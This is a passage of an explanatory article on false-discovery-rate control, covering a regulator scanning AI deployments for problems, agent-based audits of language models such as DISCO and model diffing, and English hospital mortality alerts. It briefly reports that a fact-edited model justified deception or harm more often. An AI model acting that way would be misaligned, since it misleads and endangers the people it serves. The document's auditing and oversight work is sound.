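Every rule misses some real problems, even with correct p-values. We can compare the rules using the earlier example of a month in which 100 of the regulator's 100,000 cells have real problems, each four standard errors in size. For the insurer's assistant, a problem of that size means 56 extra complaints, or a complaint rate of 2.56% instead of 2%.

The result in such a cell is 4 plus chance variation. It passes a threshold of z sigma with probability Φ(4 − z), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x. At three sigma this is Φ(1), or 84%, and at five sigma it is Φ(−1), or 16%. The expected number of false alarms is the p-value at the threshold times 99,900, the number of unaffected cells.

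The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on the number of alarms, so finding it takes trial and error. A cutoff of 3.83 sigma, a p-value of about 6.4 in 100,000, produces about 57 real alarms and 6 false ones in the table. With 63 alarms and q at 10%, the procedure's threshold is 63 × 0.1/100,000, or 6.3 in 100,000, which is close enough to the cutoff's p-value.

| Rule | Threshold | Real problems caught | False alarms | Months needed to check every alarm |
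|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 1.64 sigma | 99 | 5,000 | 102 |
| Three sigma | 3 sigma | 84 | 135 | 4.4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 3.83 sigma | 57 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 4.89 sigma | 19 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Five sigma | 5 sigma | 16 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Benjamini–Hochberg misses 27 more real problems than three sigma but raises 129 fewer false alarms. Bonferroni misses another 38 real problems and removes the last six false alarms. Auditors who search AI models for unknown behaviours have measured a similar loss.

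The choice of rule matters most for medium-sized problems. The next table shows how many of the 100 problems each rule catches if all of them are smaller or larger than four standard errors.

| Size of each problem | Three sigma | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni | Five sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | 50 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 standard errors | 84 | 57 | 19 | 16 |
| 5 standard errors | 98 | 90 | 54 | 50 |
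| 6 standard errors | 100 | 99 | 87 | 84 |

More data would also reduce the number of missed problems. With 2.25 times as many conversations, the same rise in the complaint rate would be six standard errors instead of four, and even the five-sigma rule would catch 84 of the 100 problems.

Bonferroni catches 19% of four-standard-error problems however many there are, but Benjamini–Hochberg catches about 30% if there are 10, 57% if there are 100 and 81% if there are 1,000, because its threshold loosens in proportion to the number of cells it flags. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, warn that controlling the false discovery rate gains little over Bonferroni in genome scans, where almost every null hypothesis is true. That is right for 10 real problems, but with 100, Benjamini–Hochberg catches three times as many as Bonferroni,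 even though only one cell in 1,000 has a real problem.

### Evidence from simulations

Benjamini and Hochberg tested their procedure on small families of 4 to 64 independent tests. They varied the share of true null hypotheses from three quarters to none, spread the real effects over four sizes, and simulated each setting 20,000 times at the 5% level. Their procedure detected more real effects than Bonferroni in every setting, and the advantage grew with the number of tests and the number of real effects.

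Manly, Nettleton and Hwang (2004), in *Genomics, Prior Probability, and Statistical Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, ran 1,000 simulations of 500 tests, 80 of them with real effects, at a lenient 20% level. Benjamini–Hochberg averaged 12.1 false alarms, or 16.7% of its list, almost exactly the (m₀/m)·q that theory predicts. Its list contained at least one false alarm in all 1,000 runs. They also tried three more elaborate methods of controlling the family-wise error rate, and the best of them found only 0.4 more real effects than plain Bonferroni. So most of Bonferroni's loss comes from the goal of avoiding even one false alarm, and more elaborate methods with the same goal recover very little of it.

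Pirinen's lecture notes *HDS 2. False discovery rate* (2021) work through a single simulated dataset of 1,000 tests, 100 of which have real effects of about 3.2 standard errors. An uncorrected 5% threshold found 90 of the real effects, along with 49 false positives.

| Simulation | Tests | Real effects | Level | Caught by Bonferroni | Caught by Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini and Hochberg | 4 | 2 | 5% | 62% | 70% |
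| Benjamini and Hochberg | 32 | 32 | 5% | 42% | 65% |
| Manly and colleagues | 500 | 80 | 20% | 14.5% | 74% |
| Pirinen | 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 27% | 64% |

These settings all assume independent tests, correct p-values, and far more real effects per test than the regulator expects. They show how much the rules can differ in favourable conditions.

### Testing again on fresh data

Manly and colleagues note that repeated testing can separate real effects from flukes even when real effects are so rare that most positive results are flukes. The regulator can do this in two stages. In the first month, it keeps every cell with a p-value of 0.01 or less, which for the insurer's assistant means at least 233 complaints. About 95 of the 100 real problems pass, along with 999 flukes. In the second month, it runs Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10% on these 1,094 cells. Because the second month's data played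 no part in choosing the cells, the regulator has to correct for 1,094 tests instead of 100,000. The threshold is now 2.36 sigma, or 234 complaints, and the final list has about 90 real problems and 9 false alarms.

The gain from retesting comes from the extra data. If the regulator screened on half of one month's conversations and retested on the other half, it would catch only about 40 problems, compared with 57 from a single test on the whole month. If it already has two months of data on every cell, it does best to pool them and run Benjamini–Hochberg once, which catches about 97 problems with 11 false alarms. Retesting is most useful when each measurement costs money, because the second round covers only 1% of the cells.

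The retest misses any problem that ends before the second month. If a company rolls back a faulty update after three weeks, the retest will find nothing, even though customers were harmed. When half of the problems end before the second month, the two-stage search catches about 44 of the original 100. The two-stage search beats the single test only if roughly two thirds or more of the problems last into the second month. A lasting bias also passes the retest, so the regulator still needs negative controls.

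*Distilled Sensing* (2010) extends the idea to many rounds. Its procedure measures everything crudely, drops the places that look least promising, and spends the rest of the budget on the others. Suppose staff read samples of conversations to look for harmful advice, and have time to read one standard-sized sample per cell, in which a real problem would stand out by four standard errors. They could divide the work as follows:

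1. Spend half the time on half-sized samples from every cell. A real problem now stands out by about 2.8 standard errors.
2. Drop every cell with a below-average result. This removes half of the unaffected cells and about 0.2% of those with a problem.
3. Spend half of the remaining time on new half-sized samples from the cells that are left, drop the below-average ones again, and continue until four rounds are complete.
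4. Use the last sixteenth of the time to take a new standard-sized sample from each of the 6,300 or so surviving cells, and run Benjamini–Hochberg on these samples alone.

The staff would find about 83 problems and 9 flukes, compared with 57 problems and 6 flukes if they divided the same time evenly. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) shows that, in very large searches, the procedure can reliably tell that real effects are present if they exceed four standard errors of an even, single-pass measurement. This threshold does not grow with the number of places searched. The method does not help with complaint counts, because customers decide how many complaints there are to count.

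### Weighting the tests

Prior knowledge can also recover sensitivity. Roeder and Wasserman review a rule they published with Genovese in 2006. Before seeing the p-values, the analyst gives each test a weight of zero or more, with the weights averaging 1. Dividing each p-value by its weight and then applying Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the error guarantee. For Bonferroni, the guarantee holds because a true null hypothesis with weight w raises a false alarm with probability at most w × α/m, and the weights add up to m, so these probabilities add up to at most α. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes that the Benjamini–Hochberg version holds for independent tests and for the kind of positive dependence that the plain procedure allows.

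Suppose AI suppliers changed the models behind a tenth of the regulator's cells this month. The regulator suspects most new problems are in these cells, so it gives them a weight of 5 and the others 5/9. The table compares this with testing the updated cells alone, again at q = 10%.

| Where the 100 problems are | Caught with equal weights | Caught with weights of 5 and 5/9 | Caught by testing only the updated cells |
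|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in updated cells | 57 | 70 | 63 |
| 10 in updated cells (the update made no difference) | 57 | 52 | 6 |
| None in updated cells | 57 | 50 | 0 |

With a good guess, weighting finds 13 more problems, and with a bad one it finds 5 to 7 fewer. Ignoring the other cells finds fewer problems than using moderate weights, even when the guess is right. Roeder and Wasserman prove more generally for Bonferroni that if a few tests get large weights and the others stay close to 1, good weights increase sensitivity a lot and bad ones reduce it very little.

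They also derive the best weights for an analyst who knows the size ξ of each possible effect, in standard errors. The best threshold for each test is then

ξ/2 + c/ξ

with the same constant c for all of them. This amounts to asking for equally strong evidence everywhere, since a result T is e^(ξT − ξ²/2) times as probable with the effect as without it. If a cell with an expected shift of 4 has a threshold of 4.9 sigma, a cell with an expected shift of 2 has one of 6.8. Very small effects are not worth the allowance for error, and very large ones don't need it. In practice the analyst has to guess ξ. *Optimal weighting for false discovery rate control* (2008) simulated such guesses with random errors added, and concluded that the gain or loss depends on how much prior information the weights use about where the effects are and how large they are.

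Independent hypothesis weighting learns the weights from the data. As Obry and Dalmasso (2023) explain in *Weighted multiple testing procedures in genome-wide association studies*, it first groups the tests by some known feature, such as sample size, and splits them at random into several folds. For each fold, it finds the group weights that would produce the most alarms in the other folds, so no p-value influences its own weight. The feature must carry no information about the p-values of true null hypotheses. The number of conversations, a seemingly natural choice for the regulator, could break this condition because drift distorts the results of big deployments most. Unless the p-values allow for drift, the method would move weight to the cells with the most false alarms.

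In *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, Korthauer, Kimes and colleagues (2019) compared six newer methods, most of which use such a feature, with Benjamini–Hochberg and Storey's method. They added known effects to real yeast data and ran many other simulations. The newer methods detected modestly more real effects, and a useless feature did no harm. But two of them allowed too many false alarms in some settings, including one that did so when fewer than a fifth of the tests had real effects.

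Results on real data are more mixed. Zhang, Xia and Zou (2019), in *Fast and covariate-adaptive method amplifies detection power in large-scale multiple hypothesis testing*, report 32% more discoveries than Benjamini–Hochberg in a search for links between DNA variants and gene activity. *Leveraging biological and statistical covariates improves the detection power* tested five methods on 61 datasets about chemical marks on DNA. All five could find fewer effects than Storey's method when the feature was uninformative or real effects were very rare. Real effects are probably that rare for the regulator, with one real problem per 1,000 cells, so simple weights fixed in advance look safer.

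Weights can also come from last month's results. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* notes that weights may depend on data if they are e-values and independent of the p-values. For a suspected shift of four standard errors, e^(4z − 8), where z is last month's result, is an e-value because it averages 1 under the null hypothesis. Suppose the regulator weights each cell by 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(4z − 8). It would catch about 94 of 100 problems that lasted both months and about 48 of 100 that began this month. This weighting avoids the main weakness of the two-stage search, which permanently drops any cell that looks normal in the first month. But drift that persists between months would break the independence that the guarantee requires.

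### Pooling related cells

These rules can all miss an effect that is spread thinly across many cells. Suppose every cell in the table shifts by 0.05 standard errors, which would mean 0.7 extra complaints in deployments the size of the insurer's. The shift is too small to notice in any single cell, and it raises the number of three-sigma alarms only from 135 to about 159, at the edge of the ordinary range. The regulator can detect it by adding up all 100,000 results. If the results are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √100,000, or about 316, so the total shift of 5,000 is about 16 sigma.

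If the regulator's expected background were 0.35% too low everywhere, perhaps because a new database counts a few complaints twice, the pooled test would give the same 16 sigma as a real effect of that size. Pooling averages out independent noise but not a shared bias. The test also relies heavily on the cells being independent. If a shared influence accounts for a tenth of the variance in each cell, the average of all the cells has a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.003, and the 16-sigma result is really 0.16 sigma.

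Pooling can also hide a problem. If k of n independent measures each shift by s standard errors, the pooled result shifts by k × s/√n, which is larger than s only when k is greater than √n. For a deployment with 50 measures, at least eight must shift. An update that raises all 50 by one standard error produces a pooled result of about 7 sigma, while one that raises five of them by three standard errors produces only 2.1 sigma.

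Since the regulator doesn't know how widely a problem will spread, it can scan a tree of groups. The individual cells are at the bottom, and above them are totals for each deployment, for each measure across one AI supplier's customers, and for each measure across the whole table, with a grand total at the top. With 20 suppliers, the tree adds 3,051 tests to the original 100,000. Under Bonferroni, this raises the threshold for the insurer's assistant by less than a tenth of a complaint. Totals that share cells are positively correlated, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows for. When a supplier's total is flagged, staff can work down the tree to see whether one deployment accounts for it or all of them have shifted a little.

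Another approach shares information between related tests without merging them. Perets and Mannor estimate each test's prior probability of being null from its neighbours, and pull the estimates for isolated tests towards the overall average. One version uses the neighbours only to decide which tests are eligible for an alarm, and it controls the false discovery rate even if the choice of neighbours is wrong. Another version also uses them to rank the tests. It finds more effects when the choice of neighbours is right, but its guarantee is looser.

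Part of their gain does not come from neighbours. On 805 prompts where an AI judge compared other models with a baseline, each test had only six reference results, so its p-value could not fall below 1/7 and Benjamini–Hochberg could not make any discoveries. With a rough substitute for the p-values, it made 48. The new method, which works with the counts directly, made 167 or 168, an estimated 4% of them false, but it caught only about 31% of the real differences.

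### Detecting a problem without locating it

Between problems that a plain total reveals and problems that stand out one by one is a range where the data show that something is wrong but not where. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, work out its limits. In their model, n independent tests include a small fraction with real effects, all of the same size. They write the fraction as n^(−β) and the size, in standard errors, as √(2r ln n), so a larger β means rarer effects and a larger r means stronger ones. For very large n, some test can reliably tell that real effects are present if r is above

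β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
(1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Below this boundary, every test fails. Locating the effects requires r to be above β, because roughly n^(1−r) flukes reach the size of a typical real effect, while there are n^(1−β) real effects. When r is below β, the flukes outnumber the real effects.

With 100,000 cells and 100 real problems, β is 0.6 and √(2 ln n) is 4.8. Under the formulas, the limit is 1.5 standard errors for detecting that some cells have a problem and 3.7 for locating those cells. If the problems are between these sizes, the regulator could in principle learn that about 100 cells have a problem but not which ones.

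Donoho and Jin detect such effects with a statistic called higher criticism, which John Tukey had sketched in 1976. In Tukey's example, a psychologist is proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many thresholds. At each one, it is the number of results that pass minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of the count under chance. The statistic is the largest of these values. Above the boundary, it works even when the rarity and strength of the effects are unknown.

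Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests with 1,000 real effects of about two standard errors, and higher criticism clearly separated these datasets from pure noise. This is possible because the real effects increase the number of large results. Chance alone would produce about 233 results above 3.5 sigma, with a standard deviation of 15, and the real effects raise the count to about 305, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations. But three quarters of the results above that threshold are false positives, and Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10% would typically find at most one of the 1,000 real effects.

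The regulator's table is too small for higher criticism to work as well. With 100 problems of two standard errors among 100,000 cells, the excess is only about 1.4 standard deviations at the best threshold, even though two standard errors is above the theoretical limit of 1.5. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) gives simulated critical values, which show that higher criticism must reach about 3.3 to be significant at the 5% level in a search of this size. If similar problems kept occurring, a year of monthly tables analysed together would show an excess of about 4.8. The 2004 paper warns that the sample needed can become enormous close to the theoretical limit.

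Which method has the advantage depends on how rare the effects are. If more than about √n cells have a problem (316 here), the plain total can detect even small effects. If fewer than about n^(1/4) do (18 here), no method detects them much better than Bonferroni, which looks only at the single largest result. Between these numbers, higher criticism has a theoretical advantage, and Benjamini–Hochberg is no better than Bonferroni at detecting that anything is wrong.

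Correlation is again the main practical difficulty. The 2014 review reports that standard higher criticism can perform poorly when tests are strongly correlated, and describes a version that uses the correlations if they are known or can be estimated accurately. In the regulator's table, monthly swings caused by a shared influence would hide the small excess that higher criticism is meant to detect.

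Disease surveillance already uses the statistic. Health researchers compare this week's cases in each postcode area with past weeks and look for a small excess spread over a few areas, since an early outbreak may not stand out in any one of them. A regulator that detected a similar excess among one supplier's deployments would not know which company to investigate, but it could focus its next measurements on that supplier's deployments.

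## Searching AI models for unknown behaviours

The regulator's 50 outcome measures can only reveal problems that somebody thought to measure. To find others, auditors now use an AI agent that questions the target model, reads its answers and proposes patterns, such as longer recipes in French than in English. Nobody lists the possible patterns beforehand, and the agent chooses what to test next after seeing earlier results. The number of tests therefore depends on the data, which the standard procedures don't allow.

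Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied this problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They distinguish a single bad answer, which shows that a model can go wrong, from a pattern, which predicts which questions it will get wrong. Each proposed pattern comes with a null hypothesis that data can reject, such as that the model exceeds 100 words in at most 20% of its summaries of famous novels.

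### How often unaided agents are wrong

Madras and colleagues gave agents five tasks and a fixed number of questions for each. The agents and targets were Gemini, GPT and Claude models. They tried five ways of searching without any statistical test:

- asking the target model to describe its own behaviour
- spreading the questions evenly over a fixed list of categories
- covering fewer categories but repeating each question
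- adapting each batch of difficult questions to the previous answers
- doing the same while keeping a research log of every question and answer

No list of the target models' true behaviours exists, so Madras and colleagues re-tested each finding with 100 new queries. They then estimated the share of findings that were false, mainly by applying Storey's method to the new p-values. They also used a simpler estimate, which counts a finding as false if its new p-value is above 0.05.

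| Task | What the agent looks for | Queries | Estimated false share, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | Dishes whose recipes are longer in French than in English | 900 | 8% to 97% |
| Hedging | Questions that the model answers without hedging words | 600 | 14% to 100% |
| Cats | Prompts that produce too many cats of one colour | 400 | 31% to 49% |
| Handedness | Prompts that produce too many right-handed people | 400 | 71% to 100% |
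| Symmetry | Patterns that the model can mirror correctly | 400 | 41% to 94% |

Overall, the estimated false discovery rate of unaided agents was roughly 40% to 95%, depending on the search method. Agents with a research log did best, but 27% of their findings were false on the two text tasks and 53% on the three image tasks. Asking the target model about itself was the least reliable method on the text tasks, with a false discovery rate of 93%.

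The re-test has limited sensitivity. If a model writes long summaries 25% of the time and the null hypothesis allows 20%, a re-test of 100 queries will miss the difference about 70% of the time. The simpler estimate would then count a real finding as false, so some of the errors attributed to the unaided agents may be small real effects.

### Evidence as a bet

Madras and colleagues lower the FDR using e-values, which are easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Someone starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, and the e-value is the money left after the data come in. The odds are set so that the e-value averages at most $1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching $50 is at most one in 50.

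A p-value can set the payout. One formula from a family that they use pays

e = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.25 returns the original dollar, and a p-value of 1 returns 50 cents. The conversion is cautious, since a p-value of 0.01 pays only $5, which is an e-value of 5. If the null hypothesis is true, the payouts average exactly $1.

The advantage of e-values appears when tests are repeated. If the bettor stakes all the winnings on a new round with new queries, the e-values multiply, and the product is still an e-value. Three rounds that each give p = 0.01 turn $1 into $125. The product of p-values, however, is not a p-value. Two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but chance alone produces a product that small about 17% of the time. The bettor may also stop at any point, so an agent can return to a promising pattern and drop a poor one.

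The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. With m hypotheses and a target of q, it finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ m / (q × k)

and reports the top k. In the word-count task, an agent that uses 30 queries per round can test at most 30 hypotheses. At q = 10%, a single finding then needs an e-value of 300, while ten findings need 30 each.

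To prove this, suppose a true null hypothesis with e-value E appears on a list of A findings. Then E is at least m/(qA), so the hypothesis's share of the list, 1/A, is at most qE/m. Adding these shares shows that the false share of the list is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. There are at most m of these e-values, and each averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most q. The guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

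This protection reduces sensitivity. If the regulator used the e-value e^(4z − 8) for each cell in its month with 100 real problems of four standard errors each, it would catch about 26 of them at q = 10%, compared with 57 under ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg and 19 under Bonferroni. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which also allows any dependence between tests, would catch about 28.

Madras and colleagues added the e-value procedure to each of the five search methods. The agent used half its queries to search and the other half to test the hypotheses it proposed. On the text tasks, the average FDR fell to 2% or less for every method. On the image tasks it fell to between 7% and 19%, so some methods missed the 10% target. Madras and colleagues suspect that these agents sometimes worded their hypotheses in ways that no test could properly check. With the same number of queries, the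 methods made on average 36% fewer true discoveries with the procedure than without it.

### Correcting only for the hypotheses tested

Part of the loss comes from fixing m in advance. An agent that keeps returning to promising patterns might test only 12 hypotheses out of a possible 30. A single finding would still need an e-value of 300, although 120 would be enough if m were 12.

The analyst can't simply use the final number of hypotheses, m, because the agent may have chosen it in response to the results. Suppose an agent stops proposing new patterns as soon as one of them gets a large e-value. If that e-value is a fluke, the search ends with few hypotheses and a low threshold, which the fluke is more likely to pass. In the proof, m is then no longer a constant, so the average of E/m can be larger than it should be.

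DISCO, the solution by Madras and colleagues, limits the information the agent receives. When the agent chooses the next hypothesis, it receives the wording of earlier hypotheses, how many rounds each has had, and which of three bands its e-value falls into. The program abandons a hypothesis if its e-value is below 0.99 and stops testing it at 50 or above, because the evidence is already strong. Between these values, a hypothesis can have up to three rounds. The agent never receives the target model's answers, and a separate call to the model, with no memory of the search, writes the queries.

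Once the bands are known, the exact e-value of a true null hypothesis gives no further information about what the agent did, including how many hypotheses it tested. The analyst can therefore use the actual count, after a small adjustment calculated from simulated flukes. However, the guarantee fails if a fluke's e-value reaches 50. The estimated chance of this averaged about 4% per run on the text tasks and 2% on the image tasks. With a 10% target, the overall FDR limit for the text tasks is therefore nearer 14%.

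The table gives the average number of findings per run that passed the re-test, with the estimated FDR in brackets.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with research log, no test | 4.0 (27%) | 3.5 (53%) |
| The same agent with the e-value procedure | 3.0 (2%) | 2.4 (10%) |
| Tests in rounds, m fixed at the maximum | 4.4 (1%) | 4.1 (0%) |
| DISCO | 7.1 (0%) | 6.9 (1%) |
| Tests in rounds, fixed threshold, no correction | 7.9 (1%) | 5.9 (1%) |

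DISCO found about two thirds more patterns than the version with a fixed m. Hiding the answers from the agent doesn't seem to have hurt the search. In another version, the agent could read the answers and the exact e-values, but this weakened the guarantee and required a stricter correction. That version found fewer confirmed patterns than DISCO on every task, averaging 5.3 against DISCO's 8.9 on text and 6.8 against 7.0 on images.

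The method in the last row of the table reports any hypothesis whose e-value reaches a fixed threshold, without adjusting for the number tested, yet it kept the FDR at about 1% and found about as much as DISCO. Most of the improvement over unaided agents therefore came from testing each pattern on new queries, not from the correction. The correction probably mattered little because the agents tested at most a few dozen hypotheses and many were true. In a simulated search where real patterns were rare, the fixed threshold did let the FDR exceed its target. The regulator's table, with one real problem in 1,000 cells, is much more like that simulation than like the agents' searches.

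Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may hold only for one way of writing the prompts. For example, an agent might correctly report that a model writes longer ratatouille recipes in French, when the difference depends on how the agent's queries ask for a recipe. Re-testing with similarly worded queries would not reveal this. The guarantee also assumes that the target model does not change during the audit, but a developer may update a commercial model in that time. Nobody knows how many patterns the agents missed, and on the symmetry task DISCO confirmed only about one per run.

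### Comparing a model with its modified version

An auditor who wants to know what an update changed has an easier problem, because the old model provides the background. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give both versions the same prompts, grouped by topic, and split each group into two sets. A strong AI model reads answers to the first set and describes how the two versions differ. A cheaper model then reads answers to the second set, without labels showing which version wrote them, and uses the description to score how likely each answer is to come from the old version.

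If the description is useful, the scores will separate the two versions. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the chance that a random answer from the old version scores higher than one from the new version. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They convert each result into a p-value and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.05 to all the descriptions from one collection of prompts. During the search, they use SAFFRON to decide which earlier findings to summarise, so that the first model can look for something new.

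The researchers tested the method by planting known differences. They told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights. They ran the search four times for each persona, using prompts about the other 35. The method recovered the planted persona in every run, but a run counted as a success if an AI judge matched at least one of up to 35 descriptions to the persona. If the judge wrongly matched 5% of unrelated descriptions, a run with 35 of them would have about an 83% chance of succeeding by luck. In a sample of 60 descriptions, the judge disagreed with the two human raters on 17% and 23% of them, about as often as the raters disagreed with each other.

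On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a description that matched the persona. The share ranged from 88% for a wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a view the model rarely expressed even when told to.

Pope and colleagues then studied three real modifications, each with three collections of prompts. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed, over three runs.

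| Modification | Personality and values (135 tested) | Sentences to complete (50 tested) | Common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model trained on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Llama model with ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Editing ten facts had surprisingly wide effects. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One edit had changed the answer to a question about where someone lived to Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires and justified deception or harm more often. Its scores on a standard test of the same personality traits, which measures only the model's tendency to answer yes or no, shifted by about 0.015 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The model made to forget Harry Potter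 left blanks and made more factual errors when it completed sentences about other subjects.

On the personality prompts, the forgetful model comes closest to having no real differences to find. None of the 135 descriptions passed in any run, whereas about seven would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. This doesn't prove that the model's personality was unchanged. With 400 answers per description, a single real difference needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass. The differences that passed on the sentence prompts averaged 0.59, so a few of that size could have been missed on the personality prompts. A widespread shift is unlikely, because the average AUC over all 135 descriptions was 0.50.

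The FDR guarantee also does not ensure that every claim in a passing description is true, because a description passes if it helps to tell the two versions apart. Many descriptions report the same change, so the roughly 90 that passed for the edited model reduce to a handful of themes. The method does not test the thematic summary that most people would read. The number of descriptions that pass depends on the scoring model. For the edited model, an average of 29 per collection passed with one scoring model, but 14 and 17 with two others.

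### Rankings, corrections and decoys

Some audits rank differences and leave the testing to others. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Its developers present it as a way to generate hypotheses. One method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) has a third model read two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, then selects the internal features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers. Choosing the largest differences does not correct for the number of features compared, so such lists are useful only as leads to test on new answers.

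*You've Changed* (2025) tests whether a company has changed the model behind a service by comparing many features of the service's text, and applies the Bonferroni correction for the number of comparisons. This correction suits the paper's conclusion, which is only that the model has changed in at least one way.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) ask which kinds of question a model gets wrong. For each property of a question, such as length, they compare the model's error rates on questions with and without it. They then shuffle the property's labels among the questions to create decoys, which show how large a difference chance can produce. A property has to stand out from the decoys and then show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out questions.

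In a controlled test with Claude Haiku 4.5, this method and Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10% confirmed the same six patterns. In one of these patterns, the model was wrong on 65% of questions that required a long chain of lookups, compared with 7.5% of the others. Neither method confirmed any pattern on two public benchmarks.

Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the errors so that every remaining pattern was a fluke. On one benchmark, with 41 properties and 100 decoys, their method selected at least one property in 23% of the shuffled datasets, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Their rate was high largely because there were so few decoys. When every pattern is a fluke, the largest of the 141 differences belongs to one of the 41 properties about 29% of the time, and the estimated false share is then zero because no decoy has as large a difference. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate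 to about 10%. The held-out questions lowered it from 23% to 8.5% with 100 decoys, and lowered the Benjamini–Hochberg rate from 4.6% to 1.4%.

These audits used only 115 to 160 questions each, so they could miss large effects. In simulations of the same size, the decoy method confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% sensitivity only for differences of about 36 to 47 points. So the two benchmarks where it found nothing could still contain large groups of questions that the model gets wrong much more often than the rest.

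## Watching thousands of AI deployments and outcomes

For years, public bodies in English health care have scanned thousands of data series, much as the regulator would. They have also followed up the alarms, so their experience shows what investigators find when a result passes a threshold.

### Deaths in English hospitals

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's hospital regulator began in 2007 to look for unexpected deaths. It sorted patients into about 1,200 groups with similar treatment needs and followed each group in each of 160 hospital trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals. That makes nearly 200,000 possible series.

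The hospital regulator first put every series on the same scale. Dividing an excess by its standard deviation exaggerates how unusual it is when the expected count is small. If a trust expects 4 deaths and has 16, this method gives 6 sigma, while the exact probability corresponds to about 4.4 sigma. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend 2 × (√observed − √expected), which gives 4 sigma.

Analysts then allowed for differences between trusts that chance can't explain, such as some having sicker patients. They added the variance from these differences to the variance expected from chance, as Schuemie and colleagues did for drug studies. To estimate the extra variance, analysts can first replace the most extreme tenth of results at each end with a less extreme value. Otherwise, failing hospitals would inflate the estimate and become harder to detect.

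To catch problems that build up slowly, the hospital regulator kept a running total for each series:

new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + 2 × (z − 1)]

Here z is the latest result in sigma. The total rises when z is above one and falls when it is below. Because the total never falls below zero, a run of good years at a hospital can't hide a later bad one.

Suppose monthly complaints about the insurer's assistant rise by 28, or two standard errors, and stay at that level. The total then grows by about 2 a month. In an ordinary series, the chance that the total is above h at any given time is roughly 0.32 × e^(−h). The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for a month with 100 real problems is 6.4 in 100,000, so it corresponds to a total of about 8.5. The assistant's total would reach that in four or five months. A test of one month's data at the same threshold would catch the problem in only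 about one month in 30.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues prefer to convert these totals to p-values and control the false discovery rate. But the threshold then changes with the data, which is hard to justify to the public. They found that keeping the false discovery rate below 10% usually led to a threshold near p = 0.001, so the hospital regulator fixed the threshold at that value.

The hospital regulator's scan raised about 30 alerts a quarter. This is surprisingly few, since chance alone would put about 200 of 200,000 series below p = 0.001 at any one time. The regulator merged some groups with few patients into larger ones, so it was probably testing far fewer than 200,000 series, or its p-values were too large.

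Between August 2007 and July 2008 there were 85 alerts. Staff first checked for recording errors and for differences between patients that the adjustment had missed, and took only 42 alerts up with the trusts. In 2009–10, about 30% of mortality alerts led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. The other 70% were not necessarily flukes, because a change in how a hospital records diagnoses can produce a real statistical anomaly with a harmless cause. No choice of the false discovery rate threshold q protects against such anomalies, and an AI regulator should expect many of them too.

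The Mid Staffordshire trust set off alarms on this scan and on a separate one at Imperial College from mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed its coding of patient records, and months passed before an investigation began in March 2008. The investigation found sustained excess mortality and many organisational failures, so the scan had correctly detected a problem.

The hospital regulator also used data to decide which trusts to inspect. It inspected the 10% that looked riskiest, plus a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors found that trusts had wrongly declared that they met a standard in 26% of the targeted checks and 13% of the random ones. Without the random checks, the regulator could not have known that targeting found twice as many wrong declarations per check.

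A later tool, Intelligent Monitoring, did worse. Researchers found that its risk scores did not predict the ratings that large inspection teams went on to give the same trusts. A scan can predict inspectors' ratings only if it measures what they count as quality. In UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, Professor Demeritt, one of the researchers, points out that countries define quality differently, with Germany stressing the success of surgery and France the patient's experience.

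### Weekly scans for outbreaks

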